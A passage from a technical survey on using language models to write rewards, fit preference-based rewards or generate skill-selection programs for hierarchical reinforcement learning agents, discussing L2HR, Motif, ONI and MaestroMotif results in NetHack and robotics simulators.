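| Rescue World | Deliver food and medical supplies on a grid | Finish one type before switching | Avoid danger zones while carrying supplies |
| iTHOR | Move apples and eggs from a table to a sink | Alternate between the types | Avoid a stool when handling eggs |
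| Kitchen | Make a salad | Chop tomato, then onion, then lettuce | None, because the skills are fixed |

Qian and colleagues began with rewards written by experts, which separates what a reward can express from what a language model can write. With expert hierarchical rewards, every policy fully satisfied the preference about order in all three domains. With expert flat rewards, every policy did so in Kitchen, but none did in the other two domains.

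Despite the two zeros, a flat reward could produce compliant behaviour in both environments. In iTHOR, the state lists whether each apple and egg is on the table, in the robot's grip or in the sink. A flat reward could therefore favour adding an apple when the sink holds equal numbers of each, and an egg when it holds more apples. If these rewards were large enough, the best policy would alternate as required, starting with an apple. In Rescue World, the map shows which supplies remain, so a flat reward could favour one type until none is left. Both solutions fix the order in advance. The paper's statement that flat rewards cannot capture these preferences is right if the reward must accept either order, but too strong if any compliant behaviour is acceptable.

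In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates per configuration, eight in each of three rounds. The table below shows the percentage of scored policies that achieved the highest possible score on the preference about order.

| Domain | Task reward only | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 20.00 | 12.50 | 76.92 |
| iTHOR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 87.50 |
| Kitchen | 0.00 | 10.00 | 92.86 |

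In Rescue World, one in five runs with the task reward alone happened to keep the types together, and the flat rewards did no better. Of the hierarchical policies there, 69.23% achieved the highest score on both preferences at once, compared with 12.5% of the flat ones.

These percentages leave out every candidate whose policy failed to complete the task. With at most 24 candidates, 76.92% must be 10 out of 13, and 92.86% must be 13 out of 14. Out of all 24, the hierarchical method's success rates are about 42% in Rescue World and 54% in Kitchen, and the flat method's one success in Kitchen is about 4%. The hierarchical method still has a large lead, but around half of its candidates failed at some stage.

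Flat programs also contained more code errors in every domain. In Rescue World and iTHOR, GPT-4o often invented a variable for the type last delivered. This was hard to avoid because the prompt required a reward that depended on the previous delivery, but didn't provide that information or let the program store it. Some programs relied on a guess instead. A sample flat program for iTHOR treats the last delivery as an apple whenever any apple is in the sink. It also gives a reward of 5 for each attempt to pick something up or put it down, successful or not, as long as the type it treats as due is still on the table. Since a real delivery adds only 10, an agent can collect more reward by repeating failed attempts than by clearing the table.

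The flat prompt also left out the skill descriptions and combined the two preferences in one paragraph, whereas L2HR handled each in its own prompt. The comparison therefore changes the wording, the available variables and the structure of the reward at once. A flat reward with the last delivery added to the state would have been an informative control. Without it, the results from Rescue World and iTHOR can't show how much of the improvement comes from the hierarchy and how much from one additional variable.

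Kitchen gives better evidence that hierarchical rewards are easier to write. Its state already shows which ingredients the agent has chopped, and the expert's flat reward worked perfectly, yet only one of GPT-4o's flat candidates captured the chopping order. A flat program must infer from grid coordinates whether the agent is chopping an onion, while a hierarchical program only has to check whether the next skill is "chop onion". *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that rewards for short subtasks are easier for a language model to write than one program for a whole task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a better coding model might well close some of the gap in Kitchen. Kitchen is also the domain closest to a frozen library, since its skills are hand-written controllers that L2HR never trains.

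### How the behaviour looked to people

The scores above come from formulas that the researchers wrote, so they also asked people to judge the behaviour. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the 30 who passed the attention checks, 15 each for Rescue World and Kitchen. The participants read the preferences, watched videos of agents without knowing how each had been trained, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the preferences. The agents completed the task in all the videos.

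The hierarchical agents received an average rating of 4.76 for finishing one type first and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 2.42 and 1.70 for the flat agents. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, as expected, because the state shows whether the agent is carrying something and a flat reward can use that. The ratings confirm that people can see the difference in behaviour, but not that the agents did what the participants themselves would have wanted, since the researchers had written the preferences.

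Every reward program in these experiments could read the exact position of each object from a simulator. A robot in a real home would have to estimate those positions from camera images, and Qian and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

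## Turning language-model preferences into a reward function

A language model can judge plain descriptions of what has just happened instead of writing a reward program. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of described events, fitted a reward model to its choices and used that reward model to train an agent. Earlier systems had learned from people's comparisons in much the same way, and several later systems started from Motif.

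### How Motif builds the reward

The test environment was NetHack, a game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. Between 10 and 20% of the game's screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." or "It's solid stone." Motif uses these messages as captions, and the language model receives nothing else from the game.

The first stage is annotation. Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million observations from agents at different points in their training and drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to recall what it knows about NetHack, analyse the two captions and pick the one that suggests better play. The default prompt includes a hint that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs are good. The model can also answer "none", which reduces forced guesses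 in the data.

In the second stage, a small neural network learns to give each caption a score r. If o₁ and o₂ are the two observations and y is the annotator's answer, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −E[ 1(y = 1) log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1(y = 2) log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1(y = none) · ½(log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)) ].

Here P(o₁ ≻ o₂) is the Bradley–Terry probability that o₁ is preferred to o₂, and 1(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss if the network gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and 2.12 if it gave only 0.12. An abstention counts as half a vote for each caption, so it moves their scores closer together.

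The third stage is reinforcement learning. Motif first rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then computes the reward for a message m:

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise.

N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, β is 3, and the threshold ε is the median score. The agent maximises a weighted sum of r_int and the task reward, or r_int alone when no task reward is available. The count makes the reward depend on history, so the reward is no longer Markov in the game's state.

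### A fit on three captions

Suppose the annotator compares "The door opens." with "You kill the newt!" ten times. It picks the door five times and the newt once, and abstains four times. If we count each abstention as half a win for each message, the door wins 7 to 3. In another ten comparisons, the annotator picks the newt over "It's solid stone." eight times and abstains twice, so the newt wins 9 to 1.

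The loss is lowest when the score gaps equal the log-odds, which are ln(7/3) = 0.85 between door and newt and ln 9 = 2.20 between newt and stone. If the stone's score is set to 0, the newt scores 2.20 and the door 3.04. The annotator never compared the door with the stone, but the fit implies that it would prefer the door about 95% of the time.

| Caption | Fitted score | Rescaled | Reward, first time | Reward, second time |
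|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | 3.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| "You kill the newt!" | 2.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| "It's solid stone." | 0 | −1.36 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling and the median treat the three captions as equally common. An agent that opened doors forever would receive a total reward of at most about 1.22, because the reward shrinks with the cube of the count. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, the agent got stuck in endless loops. The annotator favoured captions about armour and weapons, which is sensible for a human player, but the agent had no action for using them in this version of the game.

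The threshold also has a drawback. Captions about kicking the player's own kitten score near the bottom, but the threshold raises them to 0, the same reward as bumping into a wall. A household robot with such a reward would not be penalised for breaking a glass unless the task reward included that penalty.

Adding up the rewards raises another problem, because the annotator judged single events and the agent maximises a total. If killing each of four different monsters earns a reward of 0.35, a skill that kills all four earns 1.40 before discounting, which is more than the 1.01 earned by a skill that opens the door. The annotator might well agree with that ranking, but it never compared the two totals. The size of the gap between two rewards also reflects how consistently the annotator picks one caption over the other, which need not match how much better the event is. An annotator that always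 preferred 101 gold pieces to 100 would create a very large gap in reward for a difference of one coin.

### What the reward achieved in NetHack

The agent trained only on the fitted reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues found that the score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon for quick points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The score-trained agent killed its own pet in 99% of episodes, which earned it points. The Motif agent did so in about 33%, though this rate varied widely between runs. Because the threshold removes penalties, the Motif agent probably spared its pet more often because it had no incentive to kill it.

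The default prompt helps the language model by naming the game score and three ways to raise it. Without any hints, the agent still played well, but clearly worse.

Other tasks gave a reward only when the agent reached a given dungeon level. For levels 3 and 4, an agent with the task reward alone never succeeded, nor did one with random network distillation, a standard bonus for unfamiliar observations. Motif made substantial progress on both, even without the task reward, though some other novelty bonuses also helped on level 4. On the easier task of reaching level 2, Motif learned faster than random network distillation but finished with a lower success rate. Motif's success rate of about 30% at finding a character called the oracle is weaker evidence, since the agent mostly exploited a loophole in how the game detects success.

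Larger annotators gave better rewards. With the same pairs of captions, success on the level 3 task rose as the annotator grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

The prompt can also steer the agent. Klissarov and colleagues added one of three instructions to the version of the prompt that had no hints, and measured the behaviour that instruction described.

| Instruction | Behaviour measured | Change | 95% interval |
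|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | +106% | 64 to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | Descents | +17% | 9 to 26% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% | 140 to 161% |

Except for the change in descents, these effects are large for an instruction of a sentence or two. The combat instruction also raised the scores of captions about attacking the agent's own dog, which had scored near the bottom under the default prompt. Anyone using an instruction to encourage one behaviour therefore has to check which other behaviours it rewards more.

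### Scores, programs and similarities

Comparison is one of several ways to get a reward from a language model. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues group the methods into embedding similarity, feedback, reward as code, and using the model directly as a policy. Feedback includes comparisons and scores.

The simplest method is to show the language model one observation and ask for a number, say from 0 to 5, or a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful". Coarse labels lose information. For example, a binary label gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds, as Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*.

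A language model can also write the reward as code, as GPT-4o did for Qian and colleagues. An early example is the system that Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built for simulated robots. Its reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(eᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where each eᵢ is an error, such as the gap between the robot's height and a target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that error into a non-negative penalty, and wᵢ is its weight. A robot 0.3 metres tall with a target of 0.5 and a weight of 2 receives −0.4 from that term. People wrote the menu of terms in advance, and GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights in two steps. It first describes the motion in words by filling in a template, and then turns the description into code. Without the first step it often left out something necessary. When asked to open a drawer, for example, it rewarded an open drawer but forgot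 to reward moving the hand towards the handle.

A motion planner then searches for movements that maximise the reward. Across 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand, this approach solved 90%, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 wrote programs that called a few fixed skills. The fixed skills worked for tasks similar to what they already did, such as touching an object, but failed on tasks that needed new kinds of movement. The advantage came largely from the planner's freedom to invent movements, so a high-level policy with a frozen skill library would not gain it. Yu and colleagues also note that their menu has no reward terms that change over time and that some wishes, such as "walk gracefully", are hard to put into words.

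Two other systems from 2023, Eureka and Text2Reward, have the language model write the reward function itself. As Zheng and colleagues describe them, the model receives the task description, writes a program that computes the reward from the environment's state, and revises it using statistics from agents trained on the current version. This removes the fixed menu, but the prompt must contain either the environment's source code or a detailed description of the program's inputs. It is also hard to write code that computes rewards from inputs such as images and free text, which aren't already structured as variables.

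The last approach asks the model no question at all. An image encoder turns the observation into a vector v, a text encoder turns the task description into a vector u, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This reward takes little enough computation to evaluate at every step. But *Preference VLM* (2025) plots it along an expert's demonstration, where it should rise as the task nears completion, and finds that it follows the expert's progress only roughly. The paper considers it too coarse for handling objects. For example, two images of a gripper near a drawer may both match "open the drawer" quite well, even if the drawer has moved in only one of them.

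### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested all four kinds of reward in four domains: five difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and three robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The annotators were open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. Each agent learned from the language model's reward alone, with ten runs per condition and no tuning of the learning settings. GPT-4o also acted directly as the policy in every domain, with more elaborate prompts that included worked examples.

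Only the preference method produced a useful reward in every domain. Direct scores did almost as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack, and embedding similarity did worst overall. GPT-4o used as the policy matched the preference method on the web tasks but did clearly worse in the other three domains. Agents trained on preference rewards averaged 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. However, the MetaWorld part of the preference average used an annotator fine-tuned for the task.

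Code did badly until it had help, as the MetaWorld results show.

| Source of the reward | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from images | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from the robot's state | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o, from the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3, from the robot's state | Background knowledge of the environment | 10% |
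| Preferences by PaliGemma, from images | None | 72% |

The three best results are roughly level, given their margins of error of 6 to 8 points. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 with the same help suggests that the quality of reward code depends heavily on the strength of the model writing it. Preferences have the clearest advantage when good state variables or a strong code-writing model is unavailable.

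The study gives weaker support to the idea that comparing is easier than scoring. In MetaWorld, the "preference" prompt has the model judge whether the first image satisfies the task and then whether the second does, so the model never directly compares the two. The prompts in the other domains do call for a comparison, but a reward model is then fitted to the answers, which averages out some of the annotator's mistakes. The direct score, as the paper describes it, goes straight to the agent. Fitting a reward model to the scores as well would have separated the effect of comparing from the effect of averaging.

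### Why a comparison may be easier

Klissarov and colleagues started from the observation that evaluating something is often easier than producing it. Motif's annotator can judge that an open door is usually better than a stone wall without working out which NetHack command opens the door. In the 2024 study, language models predicted the exact next observation after an action 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. They were also poor at telling the true next observation from a random one. A model that predicts the consequences of actions poorly can still recognise progress once it has happened.

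This argument applies to primitive actions, and hand-built skills were deliberately excluded from the comparison. Choosing between skills such as "go to the kitchen" and "grasp the cup" may be much closer to what language models have learned.

Comparisons may also be preferable to scores because the annotator does not have to keep to one scale over thousands of separate queries. If a scoring annotator's scale drifts, a 3 on one query may mean something different from a 3 on another. With comparisons, the scale comes from fitting the reward function to overlapping pairs.

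But the advantage of comparisons over ratings is not settled. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to absolute ratings and reports that they allow more effective and efficient use of the model's feedback than comparisons do. Because it also trains a reward model on the answers, it is a better guide to the difference between ratings and comparisons than a test that uses the raw score as the reward.

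Preferences can also make delayed rewards easier to learn from. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the fitted reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, so the agent learned much faster than from a reward at the goal alone. Klissarov and colleagues found that the fitted rewards correlated with the value estimates of well-trained agents, almost perfectly in Wordle. This is probably because the language model was prompted to choose the observation that shows more progress, which is close to what a value function measures.

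### Captions, coverage and new states

Motif assumes that the captions mention everything that matters. If the robot's caption reads "the cup is in the sink", neither the annotator nor the reward model can detect whether the robot went past the sleeping dog on the way. The annotator must also interpret the captions correctly. When researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the fitted reward correlated poorly with the true values, and adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. On a MetaWorld task of sweeping an object into a hole, preference rewards gave only 15% success, and fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images raised this markedly.

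The second assumption is that the dataset covers the kinds of events the agent will meet. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by removing the pairs from high-scoring episodes, or from both the best and the worst episodes. Performance barely changed until only a few tens of thousands of pairs were left, and then it collapsed. Narrowing the range of episodes also reduced the number of pairs, so the test can't show which of the two caused the collapse. The observations also came from agents that had trained on the game score for up to a billion steps. Zheng and colleagues object that collecting a varied dataset often requires a workable reward, which is what the method is supposed to provide.

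Third, the reward must stay valid in the situations that the trained agent reaches, even if no agent in the dataset reached them. Motif's reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so nothing corrects its scores in those situations. This mattered when the 2024 study replaced Motif's count with a prompt that showed the annotator two short sequences and told it to avoid repetition. The prompt worked as well as the count when the annotator labelled the agent's new experience during training, but performance collapsed when all the labels came from a dataset collected beforehand.

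Zheng and colleagues made this kind of relabelling a routine part of training with a system called ONI. While the agent plays, a language model on a separate machine labels captions from its recent experience, newest first, and the reward model keeps updating. Training doesn't wait for the labels and keeps 80 to 95% of its normal speed. In a run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04% of the observations. ONI matched Motif on a range of NetHack tasks without any dataset collected in advance, though it still depends on captions. Labelling during play largely removes the coverage assumption and reduces the risk from new states, but the agent can still exploit a wrong score until a label corrects it.

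### From captions to images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so using them as annotators can remove the need for captions. *VLP* (2025) trains its own preference model to compare whole videos given an instruction, so its comparisons can account for what happens between the first frame and the last. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the preferences and skips the reward model. This removes one source of error but leaves no reward function that a different high-level policy could reuse. Images can still leave out information, since a single frame shows only one moment.

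Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, change how the agent uses the fitted score. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's own experience, and new labels keep arriving throughout training. The method turns the fitted score r into a potential Φ(s) = 0.9σ(r(s)), where σ is the logistic function, and sets Φ to 0 in terminal states. At each step it adds

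γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The agent therefore earns a bonus for moving to a better-looking state and pays it back for leaving. Suppose a cupboard's potential is 0.3 when closed and 0.6 when open. Without discounting, opening it adds 0.3 and closing it subtracts 0.3, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the two.

The same cancellation happens inside a skill. When a skill runs for k steps, the bonuses add up to γᵏΦ(end) − Φ(start), so a high-level learner can compute this part of the reward exactly from the skill's first and last images. It must still add up the task reward at every step.

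The bonuses over an episode add up to a total that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policies are optimal, no matter how wrong the annotator is. Müller and Kudenko use this guarantee to justify a cheaper, less accurate annotator. They report faster learning in MetaWorld and a simulated kitchen, with larger gains from more accurate labels. Bad labels can still slow learning, and an agent that stops training early may not have reached an optimal policy.

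The guarantee is relative to the task reward, which in the experiments is 1 for reaching the goal. Without a task reward, the shaping bonuses give every policy that finishes the episode the same discounted total from a given start.

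## Whether the language model should supply a reward, a prior or a program

Once an agent has its skills, a designer can use a language model's judgement in the high-level policy in three ways:

- As a reward, the judgement is what the high-level policy learns to maximise.
- As a prior, it makes the agent likelier to try some skills during training, while a separate task reward remains the objective.
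- As a program, it is the high-level policy. The language model writes code that picks each skill, or picks each skill itself while the agent runs, and no training follows.

An error by the language model has different effects depending on whether its output is used as a reward, a prior or a program. Suppose the output wrongly calls for a household robot to run the dishwasher after every item it clears from the table. If the output is the reward, the robot learns to do that, and more training makes it do so more reliably. If the output is a prior and the task reward penalises delay, the robot runs the dishwasher too often at first, receives less reward and gradually stops. If the output is a program, the robot repeats the mistake every evening, but someone can find and delete the faulty line, which is much harder to do with the weights of a reward model.

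The judgement counts as a reward if it changes the objective, whether it is expressed as a number or as code. Müller and Kudenko's shaping bonuses are added to the reward but leave the optimal policies unchanged, so they act as a prior. L2HR's programs are a reward because the high-level policy trains on their output.

### How MaestroMotif makes its skills

Klissarov and colleagues presented MaestroMotif at the ICLR conference in 2025. It uses preferences to train the skills and a program to choose among them. The researchers described five skills for NetHack:

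- The Discoverer explores the current dungeon level, fights monsters and collects items.
- The Descender finds a staircase and goes down.
- The Ascender finds a staircase and goes up.
- The Merchant deals with shopkeepers, mainly by selling them items.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed or blessed.

Each skill has its own reward, derived from a language model's preferences as in Motif. Llama 3.1 70B compared pairs of observations, with a different instruction for each skill. Game messages alone gave too little context to distinguish the skills' aims, so Klissarov and colleagues also gave the model the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, the finished system achieved only about 30% of its full performance.

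A larger model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, wrote Python functions that determine when skills may start and when they stop. The Merchant and the Worshipper have preconditions, such as a shopkeeper being in view, and any running skill stops as soon as one of these holds. The model also wrote a program that chooses skills during training. This program explores the first few levels one by one, going down and then back up, and switches to the Merchant or the Worshipper whenever it can.

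Reinforcement learning then trained all five skills in the same episodes, with the program switching between them. When each skill was trained in separate episodes instead, most failed to maximise their own rewards and overall performance dropped sharply. A Merchant skill trained alone starts at the top of the dungeon and has to learn to explore before it meets a shopkeeper. In joint training, the other skills bring it to the shop. The basic skills therefore improved first and the specialised ones later, which the paper calls an emergent curriculum.

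A single network that received the active skill's label as an input worked well, but performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer. Klissarov and colleagues suspect interference between the skills' updates, since the Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

### From a request to a program

After this training, the skills stay fixed. A user describes a new task in words, and the 405-billion-parameter model writes a program that returns the next skill each time one ends. The model also writes a small simulation to test the program, reads the resulting list of choices and revises the code up to three times if the choices don't fit the request. This can take less than a minute and cost a few cents. Larger models wrote code that gave better results, and the revisions helped only the largest one.

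A program can express some strategies compactly. The entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, is a second staircase somewhere on levels 2 to 4, and the Descender may take the wrong staircase. The generated code checks which branch the agent is in and, if the agent has gone one level too far down the main dungeon, calls the Ascender and tries again. A flat agent would have to learn from its reward that going back up can be worthwhile.

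The code can also contain mistakes. One task requires the agent to eat in the Mines once it is hungry. The program printed in the paper records that the agent has eaten as soon as it selects the Discoverer to look for food, even if the agent eats nothing. The language model later writes code to read such values from the game, which may correct the error. The test might not catch it, because the language model also writes the simulation, and both can contain the same false assumption.

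### Results in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues compared MaestroMotif with agents trained separately for each task, some on a Motif preference reward for the task and others on the task reward combined with the game score. The table shows how often each method reached the Mines, the Delphi (the Oracle's home, on one of levels 5 to 9) and Minetown (a settlement deeper in the Mines).

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Preference reward for the task | Task reward plus game score |
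|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

The MaestroMotif figures are averages over nine runs, with three generated programs for each of three trainings of the skills. MaestroMotif also did better on tasks that involve interacting with the game's characters and objects. For example, its agents averaged 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers, compared with 0.08 for the preference reward.

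Three composite tasks required several steps in order:

| Task | What the agent must do | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Move between the first three levels until it has 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game | 24.8% |
| Level Up & Sell | Stay on the first level until it reaches experience level 4, then sell an item and survive 300 more steps | 7.1% |
| Discovery Hunger | Find the Mines, eat there once hungry, then reach the Delphi | 7.9% |

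The preference reward, an embedding-similarity reward and Llama choosing primitive actions all scored zero on these three tasks. MaestroMotif still failed more than 90% of the time on two of them.

The researchers also tested agents built to maximise NetHack's game score, including some that imitated an expert player. These agents collected high scores but rarely reached the three places or completed the interactions. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*: an agent can raise its score without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. The comparison shows that a reward supplied with an environment can be a poor substitute for one that describes the task. It doesn't show that programs are better than rewards, because the score-maximising agents were never given the tasks.

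### Hierarchy or program

MaestroMotif uses a program to choose among skills, whereas the preference-trained agents learn from a reward to choose primitive actions. Sorting the Gnomish Mines results by these two differences shows which comparison is missing.

| Source of the policy | Choosing primitive actions | Choosing among the five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a preference reward | 9% | No result |
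| Language model, without training | 0.1% | 46% |

The paper doesn't test a high-level policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same five skills. Its appendix mentions the idea, raises the question of what reward the policy would optimise, and suggests a Motif reward for each task. Without that experiment, the results can't show whether a program chooses skills better than a learned policy would.

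Klissarov and colleagues tested whether MaestroMotif performed better only because its prompts contained more knowledge of the game. When they gave the same information to the preference-reward baseline, it still reached the Mines in only 9% of episodes and the Delphi in 1.7%. But the skills also contain useful knowledge. The Merchant and Worshipper skills do almost exactly what the interaction tasks measure, and the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks.

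Later work suggests that the skills account for much of the gain. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on NetHack with and without a library of 78 handwritten skills. GPT-5 entered the Mines in 3% of episodes when it chose primitive actions and in 47% when it chose skills. It had no task-specific training and wrote no program in either case. Giving the same model skills to choose from therefore produced a gain of similar size to MaestroMotif's, although the test covered only 32 episodes per condition and used different skills.

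In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that hierarchy improved performance in NetHack only when the skills had their own rewards. They trained a high-level policy on the game score together with two skills, one rewarded for raising the score and the other for regaining health. In runs of 30 billion steps, this agent outperformed the flat agents. Adding the health reward to a flat agent trained on the score did not help, and neither did using a hierarchy without separate skill rewards.

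Flat agents can also do much better than 9% in the Mines, given a suitable reward and enough experience. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 40 billion steps with a reward for revealing new parts of the map. A flat agent entered the Mines in fewer than half of its episodes. With an added reward for going back up, it entered them far more often but still rarely reached the Oracle. Their hierarchical agent, whose high-level policy mixes several rewards for the lower level to pursue, often reached both the Mines and the Oracle.

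Neither study fills the empty cell, because both used different rewards from MaestroMotif's and kept training the skills. But Matthews and colleagues varied how far ahead the high-level policy looked and found that this made little difference. They conclude that their hierarchy helped mainly by improving exploration. If so, a language model might help in some of the same ways just by guiding exploration.

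### Advice that fades

Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023), in *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*, use a language model in this way. The agent has a set of frozen skills, each with a short description such as "pick up red block". At each decision, GPT-3.5 receives the goal and the last two skills used, and answers yes or no to whether the agent should use each available skill next. Those answers shift the high-level policy's probabilities:

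skill ~ Categorical[π(s) + λ log softmax(F)].

π(s) is the list of scores that the high-level policy gives the skills in state s, and F contains 1 for each yes and 0 for each no. "Categorical" means the agent draws a skill at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the combined scores. A yes therefore multiplies a skill's odds against a rejected skill by e^λ. The weight λ starts at 1, which gives a factor of about 2.7, and falls to 0 by the end of training, so the finished agent doesn't need the language model. The high-level policy learns only from a reward for completing the task.

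The advice is gentle enough to survive some errors. Take the earlier example of ten skills and a task that requires one particular sequence of five, and suppose the language model says yes to one skill at each step. An untrained policy would then find the sequence this often:

| Advice | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Right at all five steps | About 1 in 1,500 |
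| Wrong at one step | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Wrong at every step | About 1 in 220,000 |

Completely wrong advice from the language model makes the first success only about half as likely, while good advice makes it about 67 times more likely. Bad advice can still do lasting harm if training ends too soon or the policy converges on mediocre behavior before it has tried the right skills.

Prakash and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent must find keys, unlock doors and reach objects. Their agent learned faster and succeeded more often than hierarchical agents without advice, including one that received hand-designed rewards for completing subtasks. In one MiniGrid task, some keys were defective and the instruction specified which rooms to avoid, so part of the gain probably came from information that only the language model could use. The method also helped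 in two games more complex than MiniGrid and with a real robot arm that moved blocks.

The MiniGrid tests are weaker evidence of whether the agent can recover from bad advice. An agent that simply followed GPT-3.5's answers performed about as well as the trained agent, so the advice must have been mostly right. A better test would corrupt some of the answers and measure how much longer the agent took to learn.

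*Game On* (Zhang, Lampe and colleagues, 2024) also uses a model to guide exploration but not to define success. Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at an image of a simulated robot's workspace, proposes a task, splits it into steps and matches each step to an existing skill. The robot carries out the plan, and predefined reward functions score the resulting data, which are then used to train the skills further. A bad plan wastes an episode, but the reward functions still label that episode correctly. The paper reports that this method produced more varied data and better skills than exploration without the model's guidance.

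### Learning from what happens

The main argument for training the high-level policy on a reward is that experience can correct its plan. A fixed program keeps making the same choice in the same situation, however badly it turns out. Henaff and colleagues built a small game, ZombieHorde, where this kind of correction matters. The agent faces too many zombies to fight at once and must sometimes retreat to a temple to heal. Healing takes dozens of steps and earns no reward, but it lets the agent win later fights. Flat agents stopped improving at about five kills, while a learned high-level policy kept improving by switching between fighting and healing. A program could do the same, but someone would have to work out the health level at which to retreat, which the learned policy discovered by playing.

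Cupiał and colleagues provide the closest evidence for a frozen library. Two small language models chose among the same fixed skills before and after reinforcement learning. The reward was the change in game score, summed over each skill's primitive steps. In a separate condition, the models first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, had chosen the skills. The table shows the average deepest dungeon level reached.

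| Training of the high-level policy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 2.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.85 | 5.51 |
| Imitation | 4.58 | 4.70 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 5.52 | 5.86 |

Learning from experience roughly doubled the depth that each untrained model reached, although the skills never changed. It also improved on the imitated choices, which served as a prior. The reward was still the flawed game score, but the agents also did better on a separate measure of progress through the game. The experiment used only three training runs per condition and did not include a generated program, so it can't show how a trained policy would compare with MaestroMotif's code.

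Programs have the advantage when training a policy for each task would take too much compute. The methods compared with MaestroMotif needed several GPU-days for each task, while MaestroMotif's program was ready in minutes at most. A program also tracks conditions such as "after getting hungry" in a few named variables that a person can read. On the composite tasks, a learned policy would have to discover the whole sequence from experience, and it would rarely receive a reward given only at the end.

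A designer can also combine the approaches by starting with the language model's program and training a high-level policy that initially imitates it. The results with imitation make this promising, though Cupiał and colleagues imitated a language model's direct choices, not code. Klissarov and colleagues suggest having the language model rewrite its program after reading records of what happened in the real game. The program could then also improve with experience, but something would still have to judge whether the outcome was good.

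With a trusted task reward, that judgement doesn't depend on the language model. When a new task comes without a reward, as the owner's requests do, the model may have to supply both the reward and the plan. Training can then correct a plan that scores badly, but not a mistake that appears in both. For example, if the plan is to run the dishwasher after every item and the reward also favours doing so, training will reinforce the error.

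## Comparing plans when the skills are imperfect

A language model that compares plans has to guess how well the robot will carry them out. Suppose the robot can take the glasses on a table to the kitchen all at once on a tray or one at a time. The tray is better if the robot can hold it level, and worse if the robot often drops it. The written plans are the same in either case, so the model can't tell from them alone which is better.

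### Supervising work that is too long to check

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, NeurIPS 2024) analyzes this problem most directly. "Scalable oversight" means supervising work that is too long or complex for a person to check directly. The paper's running example is a long essay, in which a high-level policy chooses the arguments and a low-level policy writes each one out. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

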